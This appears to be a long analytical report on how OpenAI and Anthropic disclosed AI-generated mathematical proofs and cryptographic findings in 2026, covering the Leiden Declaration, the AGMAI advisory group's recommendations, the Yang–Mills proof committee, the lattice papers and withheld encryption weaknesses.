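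Authors who follow the declaration add a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure" to their papers. The section covers language models, proof assistants such as Lean, and any other mathematical software, so it is broader than the conference rules on AI. It is also vaguer than some of those rules, because the declaration leaves the section's form open and an author could comply without giving a model's version or quoting a prompt. Under the declaration, reviewers who use AI should also explain how they used it.

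The declaration is much firmer about authorship. Credit and responsibility belong to people and "should not be given to automated systems". The human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the proofs and the accuracy of the citations. Because models often reproduce ideas without citing a source, authors should actively try to find out where an idea came from, and say in the paper when they can't. Otherwise readers can't tell an original idea from one whose source the authors couldn't find.

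These rules suit a mathematician who uses ChatGPT and checks its output, but they are harder to apply to a proof that no person understands. OpenAI rejects human bylines on wholly AI-generated proofs. The declaration rules out crediting the model, and nobody can meaningfully take responsibility for a proof they can't follow. The remaining option is to wait until somebody understands it. The declaration comes close to this when it suggests that mathematical societies might require human descriptions of the central arguments.

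Alper and colleagues also criticize the practice of announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper or the other information that experts need. They say companies time these announcements to suit the market and often exaggerate the importance of AI at the expense of earlier human work. They want mathematical organizations to insist on peer-reviewed publication and to accept press releases only as a supplement. The Philadelphia Inquirer quotes the mathematician David Bessis, who asked what incentive anyone has to sort out the mess after a claimed proof goes viral.

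The declaration doesn't bind the labs, and it acknowledges that mathematicians have no recognized role in corporate decisions. It does suggest that mathematicians consider a developer's conduct when choosing tools. In a statement of 5 August with the same title, the European Mathematical Society (2026) called the declaration's questions important and timely, but noted that views on the declaration varied widely among mathematicians and within the society's own executive committee.

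### The Fields medallists' letter and the advisory group

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published an open letter called *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians* reported 25 signatories, and El Comercio's *OpenAI reúne a un grupo de matemáticos de élite tras la polémica* (2026) later reported 27. The signatories argued that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that producing true-or-false answers ever faster could "destroy fertile ground" for new ideas. Nearly 8,000 mathematicians had endorsed the letter by 22 September, according to *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026).

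OpenAI responded by approaching several mathematicians about an external advisory board. With OpenAI's agreement, they instead formed an independent group, AGMAI, and invited others to join, according to the group's website. The group has nine members, including the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. Another member, Ulrike Tillmann, had endorsed the Leiden Declaration on behalf of the International Mathematical Union.

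The members accept no payment for the work, and the Institute for Advanced Study provides legal and technical support. Hairer writes that nobody from OpenAI takes part in their discussions, and that they have signed nothing that limits what they say in public "besides the obvious confidentiality requirements". They can give OpenAI unsolicited advice, but El Comercio reports that they don't advise on the pace of its internal progress.

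If OpenAI shows the group something in private and then leaves it out of a release, the confidentiality requirements presumably prevent members from telling other mathematicians what is missing.

Hairer knew that labs could ignore the group's advice and expected them to use it for publicity. He joined because he thought mathematicians who refuse to explain how a lab could do better can hardly complain when it does badly. Jerome Buzzi, a mathematician who commented on Hairer's post, doubted that the companies lacked advice, since they could easily have hired academics if they had wanted to meet academic standards.

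OpenAI had recently announced that its model had solved more than 100 open problems, without saying which. AGMAI asked mathematicians what a responsible release would look like in that situation, and reports that "a clear plurality of respondents" supported its recommendations. A plurality can be less than half, and those who replied may have had stronger views than most, but they belong to the community that would have to read the proofs.

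### What the group asked labs to do

OpenAI wanted advice on how to publish its results, but AGMAI would rather it had not run the tests, and opened by asking for an end to tests on proprietary models. According to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*, the group is concerned about a two-tier system in which labs outrun everyone else and mathematicians become alienated from their own subject.

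For labs that carry on anyway, AGMAI's guidance depends on whether anyone understands the proof. A mathematician who fully understands a proof should handle it like any other by posting it, submitting it to a journal and giving talks about it. If nobody understands the proof, a case the Leiden Declaration leaves largely unresolved, the lab has extra duties.

The lab should first make the proof easier to read. It should search the literature for related ideas and have a model rewrite the proof as an ordinary paper, with precise statements and a friendly introduction. AGMAI accepts that models may not yet write as well as mathematicians, but expects labs to do the best they can rather than leave this work to the mathematicians who read the proofs.

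The lab should then deposit the paper in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls. Each paper needs a permanent, citable identifier, and the repository should record later changes. Ideally, readers could also comment there.

The group wants labs to disclose facts about the model and the process, and encourages them to publish the model's original, unedited output too. For a large batch, it says the lab should list all the results in a separate public document, along with the number of failures and how it chose the problems.

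AGMAI wants Lean proofs "as far as possible". If a Lean version would take too long, it says the lab should publish without one and state clearly what a computer has checked. The group also suggests including data that match the written proof to the Lean code. A week later, Bastounis and colleagues found mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work, which show why such data would be useful.

A lab that releases proofs nobody understands should also help pay for the work of understanding them. Existing non-profit institutions should decide how to spend the money, so that neither the lab nor AGMAI controls the research.

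### The release of 6 October, item by item

OpenAI's 722 manuscripts fall into 372 families. A family can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI followed about half of the group's requests in part and only one in full.

| AGMAI's request | What OpenAI did | Followed? |
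|---|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models | Said it was important to continue | No |
| Name the model | Called it an "internal frontier model" and linked to the Navier–Stokes announcement, which doesn't name it either | No |
| Publish the prompts | Withheld them | No |
| Summarize the reasoning for each result | Published summaries for 10 of the 372 families | Partly |
| Give the time and cost for each result | Gave an average, equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking | Partly |
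| Explain how it chose the problems | Said they came from an internal evaluation | Partly |
| Give the number of failures | Said the model had attempted about 4,000 problems | Partly |
| Provide Lean proofs as far as possible | Provided them for about 42% of the main results | Partly |
| Use a repository that no lab controls | Used its own repository on GitHub | No |
| Record later changes | Keeps earlier versions public | Yes |
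| Cite related work and write readable papers | Produced papers of very uneven quality and promised to improve | Partly |
| Fund work on understanding the results | Promised workshops, conferences and special programmes, without dates | Not yet |

The model's name and the prompts would have been among the easiest items for OpenAI to supply because it already had them, whereas writing hundreds of readable papers or Lean proofs takes time. OpenAI gave no reason in its announcement for leaving out the name and prompts.

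OpenAI says most results followed one fixed procedure, with a single prompt for nearly every paper, so the prompts may have been nearly identical. If so, publishing one template might have covered most of the release, and a simple template would have little commercial value. Publishing the prompts would also have let mathematicians check whether any contained a mathematical hint. Andrew Sutherland, quoted by Dent, said people should treat the single-prompt claim as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can replicate the results.

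The average computing time is least informative about the results that attracted the most attention. The Free Press Journal lists two exceptions to the fixed procedure. One concerns the Riemann zeta function and is a step towards the Riemann hypothesis, and the other is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem. The three-hour average covers the whole release, so readers can't tell how long either result took. People also edited the zeta function paper to make it more readable.

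OpenAI published only the results it considered significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Subtracting 372 from 4,000 therefore doesn't give the number of problems the model failed on, because it may have solved some of the other 3,600 or so in ways that OpenAI thought too minor to include. Some of the 372 families also contain only partial solutions. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems themselves. Unlike a total, that list would show mathematicians what the model can't do.

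It also isn't clear where the problems came from. Several mathematicians told Scientific American that some problems were too specialized, or too contrary to what experts believed, for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of them. They suspected the model had posed these problems itself. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model did more of the mathematics than OpenAI has disclosed, but its success rate would be less impressive, because it could have favoured problems it could solve.

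OpenAI said it would add more Lean proofs as it obtained them. Soon after the release, Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof, and Infobae gave the same figure on 29 November. Either OpenAI had added few proofs by then or Infobae was using an old figure.

Peter Woit, who had complained about the Navier–Stokes announcement, wrote in *Slopocalypse* that OpenAI had "completely ignored" AGMAI's recommendations. The table shows that this is an exaggeration, but an understandable one, because OpenAI refused the request AGMAI put first. AGMAI declined to judge whether OpenAI had followed its advice, writing that this was "ultimately up to the mathematical community". Woit found this baffling because the group's members were in the best position to judge.

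Their silence also left room for misunderstanding. Dent wrote that the advisory group had confirmed OpenAI's breakthroughs, but International Business Times reported that the group had not endorsed them. Hairer had worried about something similar when he joined, though he expected the labs' publicity departments to cause it.

### Withdrawn papers

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October, the day after it released them. A sign error invalidated a central argument in one, and the other two relied on a construction that failed for the same reason. OpenAI added a note to each of the three explaining the gap. It also revised 14 others by repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

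Reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI credited an internal audit, but Infobae's November article, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts. The audit and the outside experts may both have found it.

OpenAI had withdrawn or revised 17 manuscripts, about 2% of the total, within a day. Few people could have read more than a handful of the papers by then, so that figure can't be used as an error rate. An OpenAI representative said the company had released about half the results without full verification. OpenAI had warned readers that some might contain errors, and it describes the manuscripts as raw research data, not polished papers. Sutherland expects most of them to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about those without a Lean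 proof.

Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. This seems sensible, since mathematicians would have had fewer papers to sort through at once and the rest could have followed as OpenAI checked them. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the list of abstracts, about 40 pages long, overwhelming.

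Lean also can't make a paper readable. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock*, a senior mathematician describes one paper on a favourite problem as so unintelligible that a journal editor would bin it. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, however, thought the citations had improved. Citing earlier work was one of AGMAI's main requests, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper had done it badly, so the advice may have had some effect.

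### Who welcomed the release and who rejected it

OpenAI said it wanted the results to "enable further progress in mathematics". It argued that testing internal models on mathematics and other sciences helps it develop tools for those fields. According to the repository, OpenAI expanded its tests because the model was already scoring about as high as it could on existing mathematics benchmarks.

OpenAI also had a reason to publish quickly. Mathematicians had criticized it in September for announcing more than 100 solutions without the proofs, and AGMAI's first principle is that labs should release significant results as soon as possible. But AGMAI also wants labs to do the literature search and rewriting before a release. OpenAI had only a week for this after the recommendations came out, though it could have started with fewer papers.

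Some mathematicians were delighted. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and ranked it above the Navier–Stokes proof. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers, wrote that the result on the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. A researcher at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, called the release "obviously the most significant moment in mathematical history". They were praising the mathematics, which doesn't conflict with most of the complaints about how OpenAI published it.

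The Association for Human Mathematics, a US professional organization, rejected the release altogether. "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done", it said in a statement two days later, quoted by The Indian Express. The association denied that the release had advanced mathematics and called the publication of more than 700 files at once a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. It accused OpenAI of disregarding scientific norms by overlooking AGMAI's opening request, and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company.

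Fuller disclosure wouldn't have satisfied the association. Its members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies or publish mathematical writing by AI, and some avoid AI in all their research. Disclosing the model's name and the prompts would help mathematicians who want to study AI-generated proofs, but the association objects to the labs' whole approach. The association's membership has grown from a reported 752 in October to more than 1,000, according to *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA*, an article on the French site Developpez.

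One member, Sam Raskin of Yale, complained to reporters that he constantly hears of leading figures in mathematics who are quietly taking money from Anthropic or OpenAI and don't necessarily disclose it. The Leiden Declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their tools but doesn't ask them to disclose income from AI companies.

### The Yang–Mills proof

Less than three weeks after releasing hundreds of proofs that no computer had checked, OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof about Yang–Mills theory but did not release the written version. Yang–Mills theory is the mathematical framework behind three of the four fundamental forces of physics. Solving the Millennium Prize problem about it requires proving both that the theory exists, meaning that it has a rigorous mathematical foundation, and that it has a "mass gap", meaning that it predicts no massless particles. OpenAI said its model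 had proved that the theory exists.

In the same 26 October announcement, OpenAI presented solutions to two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and the Exponential Time Hypothesis in computer science. Hindustan Times reported that OpenAI published the model's output for both. But OpenAI gave the 1,147-page document on Yang–Mills to a "shepherding committee" of five physicists, who would decide what to do with it.

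*Secret Unified Physics Slop* (Woit, 2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation for the earlier delay. OpenAI said the model produced the written proof on 9 September, the day after the Navier–Stokes announcement. Because the work was so long and complex, the company waited for the Lean version, which it finished on 16 October. OpenAI therefore already had the written proof when it released the 722 manuscripts, but did not mention it in that announcement. AGMAI had advised labs not to let Lean work cause unacceptable delays.

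David Gross led the committee, whose other members were Arthur Jaffe, Michael Douglas, Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov. Jaffe was well qualified to judge whether the proof answered the prize question, since he and Witten had written the official description of the problem. The committee said that before releasing the proof it would "like to be convinced that it is correct". It later explained that OpenAI had approached it with an important claim it had not expected or requested, and that it felt responsible for checking the claim before distributing the material.

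Journals normally treat manuscripts this way, but authors don't normally announce their conclusions publicly while referees are still reading the manuscript. The committee compared its role to that of arXiv's moderators, who check that papers are appropriate before posting them. A reader of Woit's blog replied that a better comparison would be moderators who posted extraordinary titles and abstracts but kept the papers to themselves. AGMAI, which includes Witten, called for OpenAI's details to be released immediately. At a meeting at the Royal Society in London on 29 October, mathematicians complained that such secrecy makes needless errors more likely and risks creating an illusion of progress.

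At first, outsiders didn't know exactly what the theorem was. Woit could only guess whether OpenAI had proved that the theory exists in unlimited space or only in a small volume, which would be a much weaker result. On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied and published the Lean code, which is about a million lines long, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

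With the code available, Woit's *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* could object more precisely. The official description of the prize problem excludes "weak-existence" unless the solver also establishes further properties of the theory. A weak-existence proof shows that a series of approximations must have some limit, but not that the limit behaves as Yang–Mills theory should. Woit argues that OpenAI proved only weak existence, whereas the committee had concluded that the model met the existence requirement. Lean can't settle whether the theorem is the one the prize requires, which is the point in dispute, since nobody doubts that it follows from its assumptions.

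The committee kept the written proof private even after it was satisfied that the result was correct. Its members said they did not "claim to fully understand" the document, and according to Woit they planned to work through it and explain it themselves. This arrangement conflicts with AGMAI's recommendation that mathematicians as a community lead the work of understanding AI's results, without direction from the labs, because a lab had given five people exclusive access. The arrangement also soon failed, as other groups were using AI agents to write and publish their own explanations from the code within hours of its release.

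Keeping the document private also made credit harder to assign. Mint reports that the proof builds on techniques Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Witten told Mint that ten mathematicians like Balaban could have finished the work by the 1990s, though he considers OpenAI's proof a "very important milestone". Until the document came out, mathematicians couldn't see how much the model had added to Balaban's methods or whether it had cited him properly.

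Levent Alpöge and Ethan Sussman, by contrast, have posted their work on Yang–Mills theory publicly as they go, including a manuscript of about a thousand pages on a three-dimensional version. They also say they have a proof for four dimensions, the case in the prize problem, but Woit describes it as tens of thousands of pages of unchecked slop. Anyone can read what they post, but a text that long is of little use to most people until someone checks and shortens it.

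By 26 November the committee had released the 1,147 pages, acknowledging "a good deal of controversy" over its decision to withhold them. Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock* reports that the document covers two other theories. One is a version of quantum chromodynamics, which describes the strong nuclear force. The other is what OpenAI had called "a unified completion of the Standard Model", the standard theory of particles and forces. Woit argues that OpenAI's description is false because that theory has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. Physicists could have raised this objection in October if the document had been public.

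The committee has published assessments of all three parts. In the one on pure Yang–Mills theory, it mainly checks that the Lean code matches the claims in the text, and Woit calls the other two "highly incomplete". He also points out that no physicist has put their name to the manuscript, so it lacks the human author whom the Leiden Declaration would hold responsible for its claims.

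## Anthropic's cryptography papers and the findings kept restricted

On 26 October 2026, the day OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills proof, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an unreleased model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. At the end of November, Anthropic published four papers on cryptography. In both cases it published the mathematics but didn't name the model. On 5 December the two companies confirmed that they had also found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on today, but they have published almost nothing about these weaknesses.

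### The 3-SAT paper

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which the solver must determine whether any combination of values satisfies a list of conditions, each involving up to three true-or-false variables. For 27 years computer scientists had generally assumed that the time this takes must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Claude found an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly.

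Anthropic posted the paper *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) on a site called Hexagon and listed itself as the only author. According to a short "provenance statement", an internal Claude research model found the core algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and "no human input". Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

The page also carries two labels, "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts". The second is unusual because none of the formats proposed for conference papers has a field for how much of the text anyone understands, though some have one for how people checked it. AGMAI's advice to labs depends on how much people understand. The label would be more useful if it also listed which parts people understand and who those people are.

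The provenance statement leaves out the model's version, the prompt, the number of agents, the running time, the cost and how many other problems Anthropic gave the model. Anthropic presumably uses "No human input" to mean that nobody supplied any mathematics, since somebody must have set the problem or at least started the run. Readers could have confirmed this from the prompt.

Anthropic had disclosed more in the summer. In July it published attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* names Mythos Preview as the model behind the HAWK attack. Willison (2026) quotes some of the prompts from the July work, in which a person repeatedly tells the model to ignore "low hanging fruit" and find something worth publishing. In August, Anthropic described how an unreleased Claude had improved a result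 about the Riemann zeta function. The account includes part of the prompt, the name of the employee who wrote it and the 650 ideas that failed before the model tried again.

| | Cryptographic attacks, July | Riemann zeta function, August | 3-SAT, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview | Unreleased research version of Claude | Internal Claude research model |
| Prompts | Several quoted | Quoted in part | None in the provenance statement |
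| Effort | 60 hours, about $100,000 | 31 million output tokens | 14 million output tokens |
| Human part | Mainly encouragement | Setting the problem and asking for a second try | "No human input" on the core algorithm; help with presentation |

Haste is a more likely explanation than security or product secrecy for why Anthropic disclosed less in October. It announced the 3-SAT result ten days after the model found it, on the same day as its main rival. Security can't explain the difference, because the July results were attacks on cryptography and 3-SAT is a problem in pure theory. The wish to protect an unannounced product can't explain it either, since the August model was also unreleased.

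Anthropic was frank about the limits of its Lean proof. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper's statement that AI models wrote the Lean version and "other instances of the same models" reviewed it. Models also compared it with the printed proof. That comparison is the weak point, because a model that misreads a definition once may well misread it the same way again. According to Novaknown, OpenAI's Lean proof covers a weaker theorem than the one OpenAI announced.

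In November Anthropic again credited "an internal research Claude model", this time with a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP problem. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes a blunter warning from the files published with the proof: "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

### Why Anthropic could publish the lattice results

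A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about lattices are so hard that cryptographers use them to protect data. One use is post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist future quantum computers that could break much of today's encryption. The US standards agency, NIST, has approved two lattice-based standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on secret keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Both use "structured" lattices, whose extra algebraic pattern makes them more efficient but may give an attacker something to exploit.

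One of Anthropic's four papers, released on 30 November, presents a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems. Its running time grows far more slowly with problem size than that of earlier methods, but at the sizes people use, it is much slower than attacks that are already impractical. The other three papers strengthen the case for unstructured lattices.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, explains why the standards survive. The speed-up appears when designers enlarge each structured component of a system, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA get stronger by adding components of the same size. The attack would need far more than 2 to the power of 1,000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, against even their weakest versions.

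Publication gave designers a reason to prepare alternatives without giving criminals anything they could use. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) reports that Anthropic tried and failed to extend the method into a practical threat. Anthropic still regards both standards as among the strongest available, though the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices.

The result may not stay harmless. CIRG expects somebody to improve the attack soon, and doesn't know whether the improvements will reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices, which use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and don't need a quantum computer. CIRG describes their running time as only slightly better than exponential, and still recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography. But these attacks show that a lab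 can't always tell which results are sensitive, since the hypothesis is about 3-SAT, which looks like a question for theorists.

Anthropic described the model behind these papers as briefly as it had in October. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* calls it "an internal Claude research model", and The Block refers to "unreleased Claude models". Neither reports a version, a prompt or a running time. Anthropic did disclose some failures, telling CIRG that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG counted this as meaningful evidence that the unstructured systems are secure.

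A failed attack is worth more as evidence if readers know how hard the attacker tried. CIRG therefore wants labs to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they spent on each. Mathematicians have asked for failure counts to judge a model's success rate, whereas cryptographers need them to decide which systems to trust. (CIRG was brief about its own methods too. A footnote discloses that its members used AI models to help optimize the attack and estimate its cost, but not which models.)

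The papers came with Lean proofs. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a blog post, links to a file in Anthropic's repository describing where those proofs depart from the papers. OpenAI had left outsiders to find such differences in its Navier–Stokes work. The Lean proofs can't establish how many computing resources the attack would need in practice. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that Keegan Ryan, an engineer at the security firm Trail of Bits, said such results are difficult to check because nobody has built the quantum computers needed to run the attacks.

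### The two weeks before publication

Anthropic gave the results to several CIRG members on 16 November, two weeks before releasing them. It also sent drafts to the US government and other outside cryptographers. In July, it had similarly told HAWK's designers about the attack a month in advance and coordinated the announcement with them.

Because of the preparation, the public got an expert assessment on the same day as the papers. But so many people knew something was coming that rumours spread first. On 27 November the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote on his blog about an approaching "major breakthrough in theoretical cryptanalysis" that would not endanger deployed systems. Two days later Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports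 that the link set off speculation, and that Weis then explained that the group was independent and his post was not an announcement. Experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused needless panic online and in boardrooms.

The title of the main paper also became public early. Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of it, a short code computed from the title that would let him prove later that he had known it without revealing it in the meantime. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) describes how Michael DeBono recovered the title by having Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable generate plausible wordings until one matched the hash. A hash hides a long document well, but a title made of standard technical terms can be guessed. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding random characters to the title before computing the hash.

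Before the paper came out, Aaronson wrote, based on its title and what he had heard, that two of the main structured-lattice problems could no longer be considered hard for quantum computers. He later added a qualification, quoted in Tsai (2026), *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*, that the computation the attack needs also rises steeply with the number of components, so its effect on real encryption might depend strongly on whether somebody can improve that scaling. If an expert like him could overestimate the result without the paper, other people had little chance of judging it correctly.

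Aaronson couldn't understand why Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as the rumours began, given that it posed no immediate danger. Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer who had obtained a draft, publicly reassured owners of Bitcoin and Ethereum before the release. He later asked why Anthropic had left that to "random folks like me". They have a point, because Anthropic could have held the papers back until CIRG finished its work and still announced at once that no deployed system was at risk.

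On 3 December, NIST (2026) responded that it had assessed Anthropic's results and "remains confident" in its post-quantum standards, and urged organizations to adopt them faster. According to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*, the agency will also reassess how much longer older encryption algorithms can protect people and publish an earlier schedule for retiring them, though it gave no dates.

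### The findings about encryption in use

A more serious matter had by then become public. On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the three bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". But in a separate notice, the NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). They may be compatible, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers had no facts to judge by.

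The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to HeadTopics' version, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, the agency wanted such work confined to small, defined teams that coordinate closely with it. The Financial Times reported that the request followed a discovery other than the lattice result. It quoted Ollie Whitehouse, technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying the discovery was new and valid but posed no immediate danger.

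Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI responded on 5 December with a joint statement on their own sites. They wrote that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics, have always existed, and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards or the public's immediate safety. The labs also wrote that these findings are unrelated to the lattice papers.

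| Who | What they have confirmed | What they have left open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Each found weaknesses in encryption now in use and reported them to the US government | Which algorithms, which models, how and exactly when |
| The three US bodies jointly | AI companies disclosed discoveries that affect some current systems | Which systems |
| NSA | The discoveries are "a significant threat" | Whether it asked for a pause |
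| UK National Cyber Security Centre | A discovery is new and valid | What it is |
| NIST | Its post-quantum standards remain secure | How long older algorithms will last |

Neither the NSA nor the labs had publicly confirmed the reported request by 6 December. The NSA did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about it. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) reports that the labs' statement didn't mention the request but defended testing models' cryptographic abilities, which AFP took to mean that the tests were continuing. The labs have restricted access to the findings, so they may have accepted something like the smaller teams while refusing to stop.

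The statement also leaves the models' part in the work unclear. For 3-SAT, Anthropic credited the core algorithm to Claude and dated it to the exact day. For the restricted findings, the two labs wrote only that researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models". This could mean that a model did everything or that a person noticed something odd in its output. Explaining who did what seems unlikely to help an attacker, though naming the algorithms could.

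### How much time secrecy buys

If the labs published a practical attack on widely used encryption, criminals could exploit it before anyone had replaced the affected systems. Withholding the details gives organizations time to move to the new standards, which rely on different mathematics.

They need a lot of time. A software maker can often fix an ordinary flaw within weeks, but nobody can patch a mathematical weakness, so everyone has to stop using the algorithm. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had originally planned. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to change how their most important systems agree on keys, until the end of 2031 to change their digital signatures, and until 2035 for the rest, according to MeriTalk. If the labs waited for the slowest organizations, they would have to keep the secret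 for almost a decade.

Secrecy can't protect everything in the meantime, because an attacker can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a method becomes available. Moving to new encryption doesn't protect messages the attacker has already copied.

The secret also seems unlikely to last that long. Two competing labs found weaknesses within months of each other, and they had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis at about the same time. The labs acknowledge in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". They don't make clear whether they found the same weakness. If they did, that would be strong evidence that a third lab could find it too, and the gap between the two discoveries would give a rough idea of how soon, but the labs are withholding the dates.

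Confirming that a weakness exists also encourages others to look for it, just as a rumour prompted OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. Governments probably had to accept this risk, because organizations wouldn't hurry to replace their encryption unless they were told something was wrong.

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, opposes slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), Goldwasser argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. In their statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cite this argument to defend continued testing. It is a good argument against a pause, since the NSA can ask two American companies to stop but can't ask everyone. Yet it also implies that the results may not stay secret. Goldwasser still favours careful disclosure over publishing everything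 at once.

Even if Goldwasser's argument is right, a pause would reduce the risk of leaks, because every new attack a lab discovers is another secret that a thief could steal or a careless employee could leak. Confining the research to a small team would also reduce that risk, and the lab could still look for weaknesses before an adversary finds them.

### Judging a claim without the evidence

The lattice scare lasted only a few days because Anthropic then published the papers. Outsiders may have to keep guessing about the restricted findings. A bank that doesn't know which algorithm is weak can still follow the official advice and adopt post-quantum encryption, but it can't tell which of its systems to move first. The Rupture Brief notes that the labs haven't said whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected. Bitcoin's price rose on the day of the statement, then fell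 back by mid-afternoon.

The Rupture Brief also warns that knowledge of where the internet's encryption fails is becoming the private property of two labs and the officials they consult. The labs say they consulted the US government closely on "what to disclose and when". The NSA protects American systems but also spies on foreign ones, so it could benefit from a weakness that other countries don't know about. So far the agency has publicly advised replacing vulnerable encryption immediately, which would make such a weakness less useful to it.

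Independent research may also become harder. Both labs are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop attacks on widely used cryptography. If those safeguards can't distinguish criminals from cryptographers, they could block the kind of AI-assisted analysis that CIRG used to estimate the resources needed for the lattice attack.

Whitehouse's comment comes closest to outside confirmation, but he is a government official and published no evidence. The labs could let CIRG's members examine the findings in confidence, as Anthropic did before the lattice release, and publish only a judgement of how serious the weaknesses are and how urgently people should act. Members of Congress could also question the labs in private. Hours before the lattice papers came out, two members asked for a classified briefing with both companies on whether advanced AI could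 break encryption.

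## Software flaws found by AI and disclosed in stages

Anthropic and OpenAI have set no date for publishing the encryption weaknesses they are keeping secret. Labs can usually set a date for ordinary software flaws, because programmers can fix them and users can install the fixes. Under the standard procedure, called coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw privately to the software's maintainers and publish the details once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. AI labs now follow this procedure for thousands of flaws at a time, and announce how many their models have found long before they can describe most of them.

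### From private report to publication

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out these steps, with new deadlines for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027:

1. A model finds a possible flaw, and a human security researcher generally confirms it.
2. Anthropic reports the flaw privately to the maintainer, labels the report as AI-found, and includes a suggested fix if it has one.
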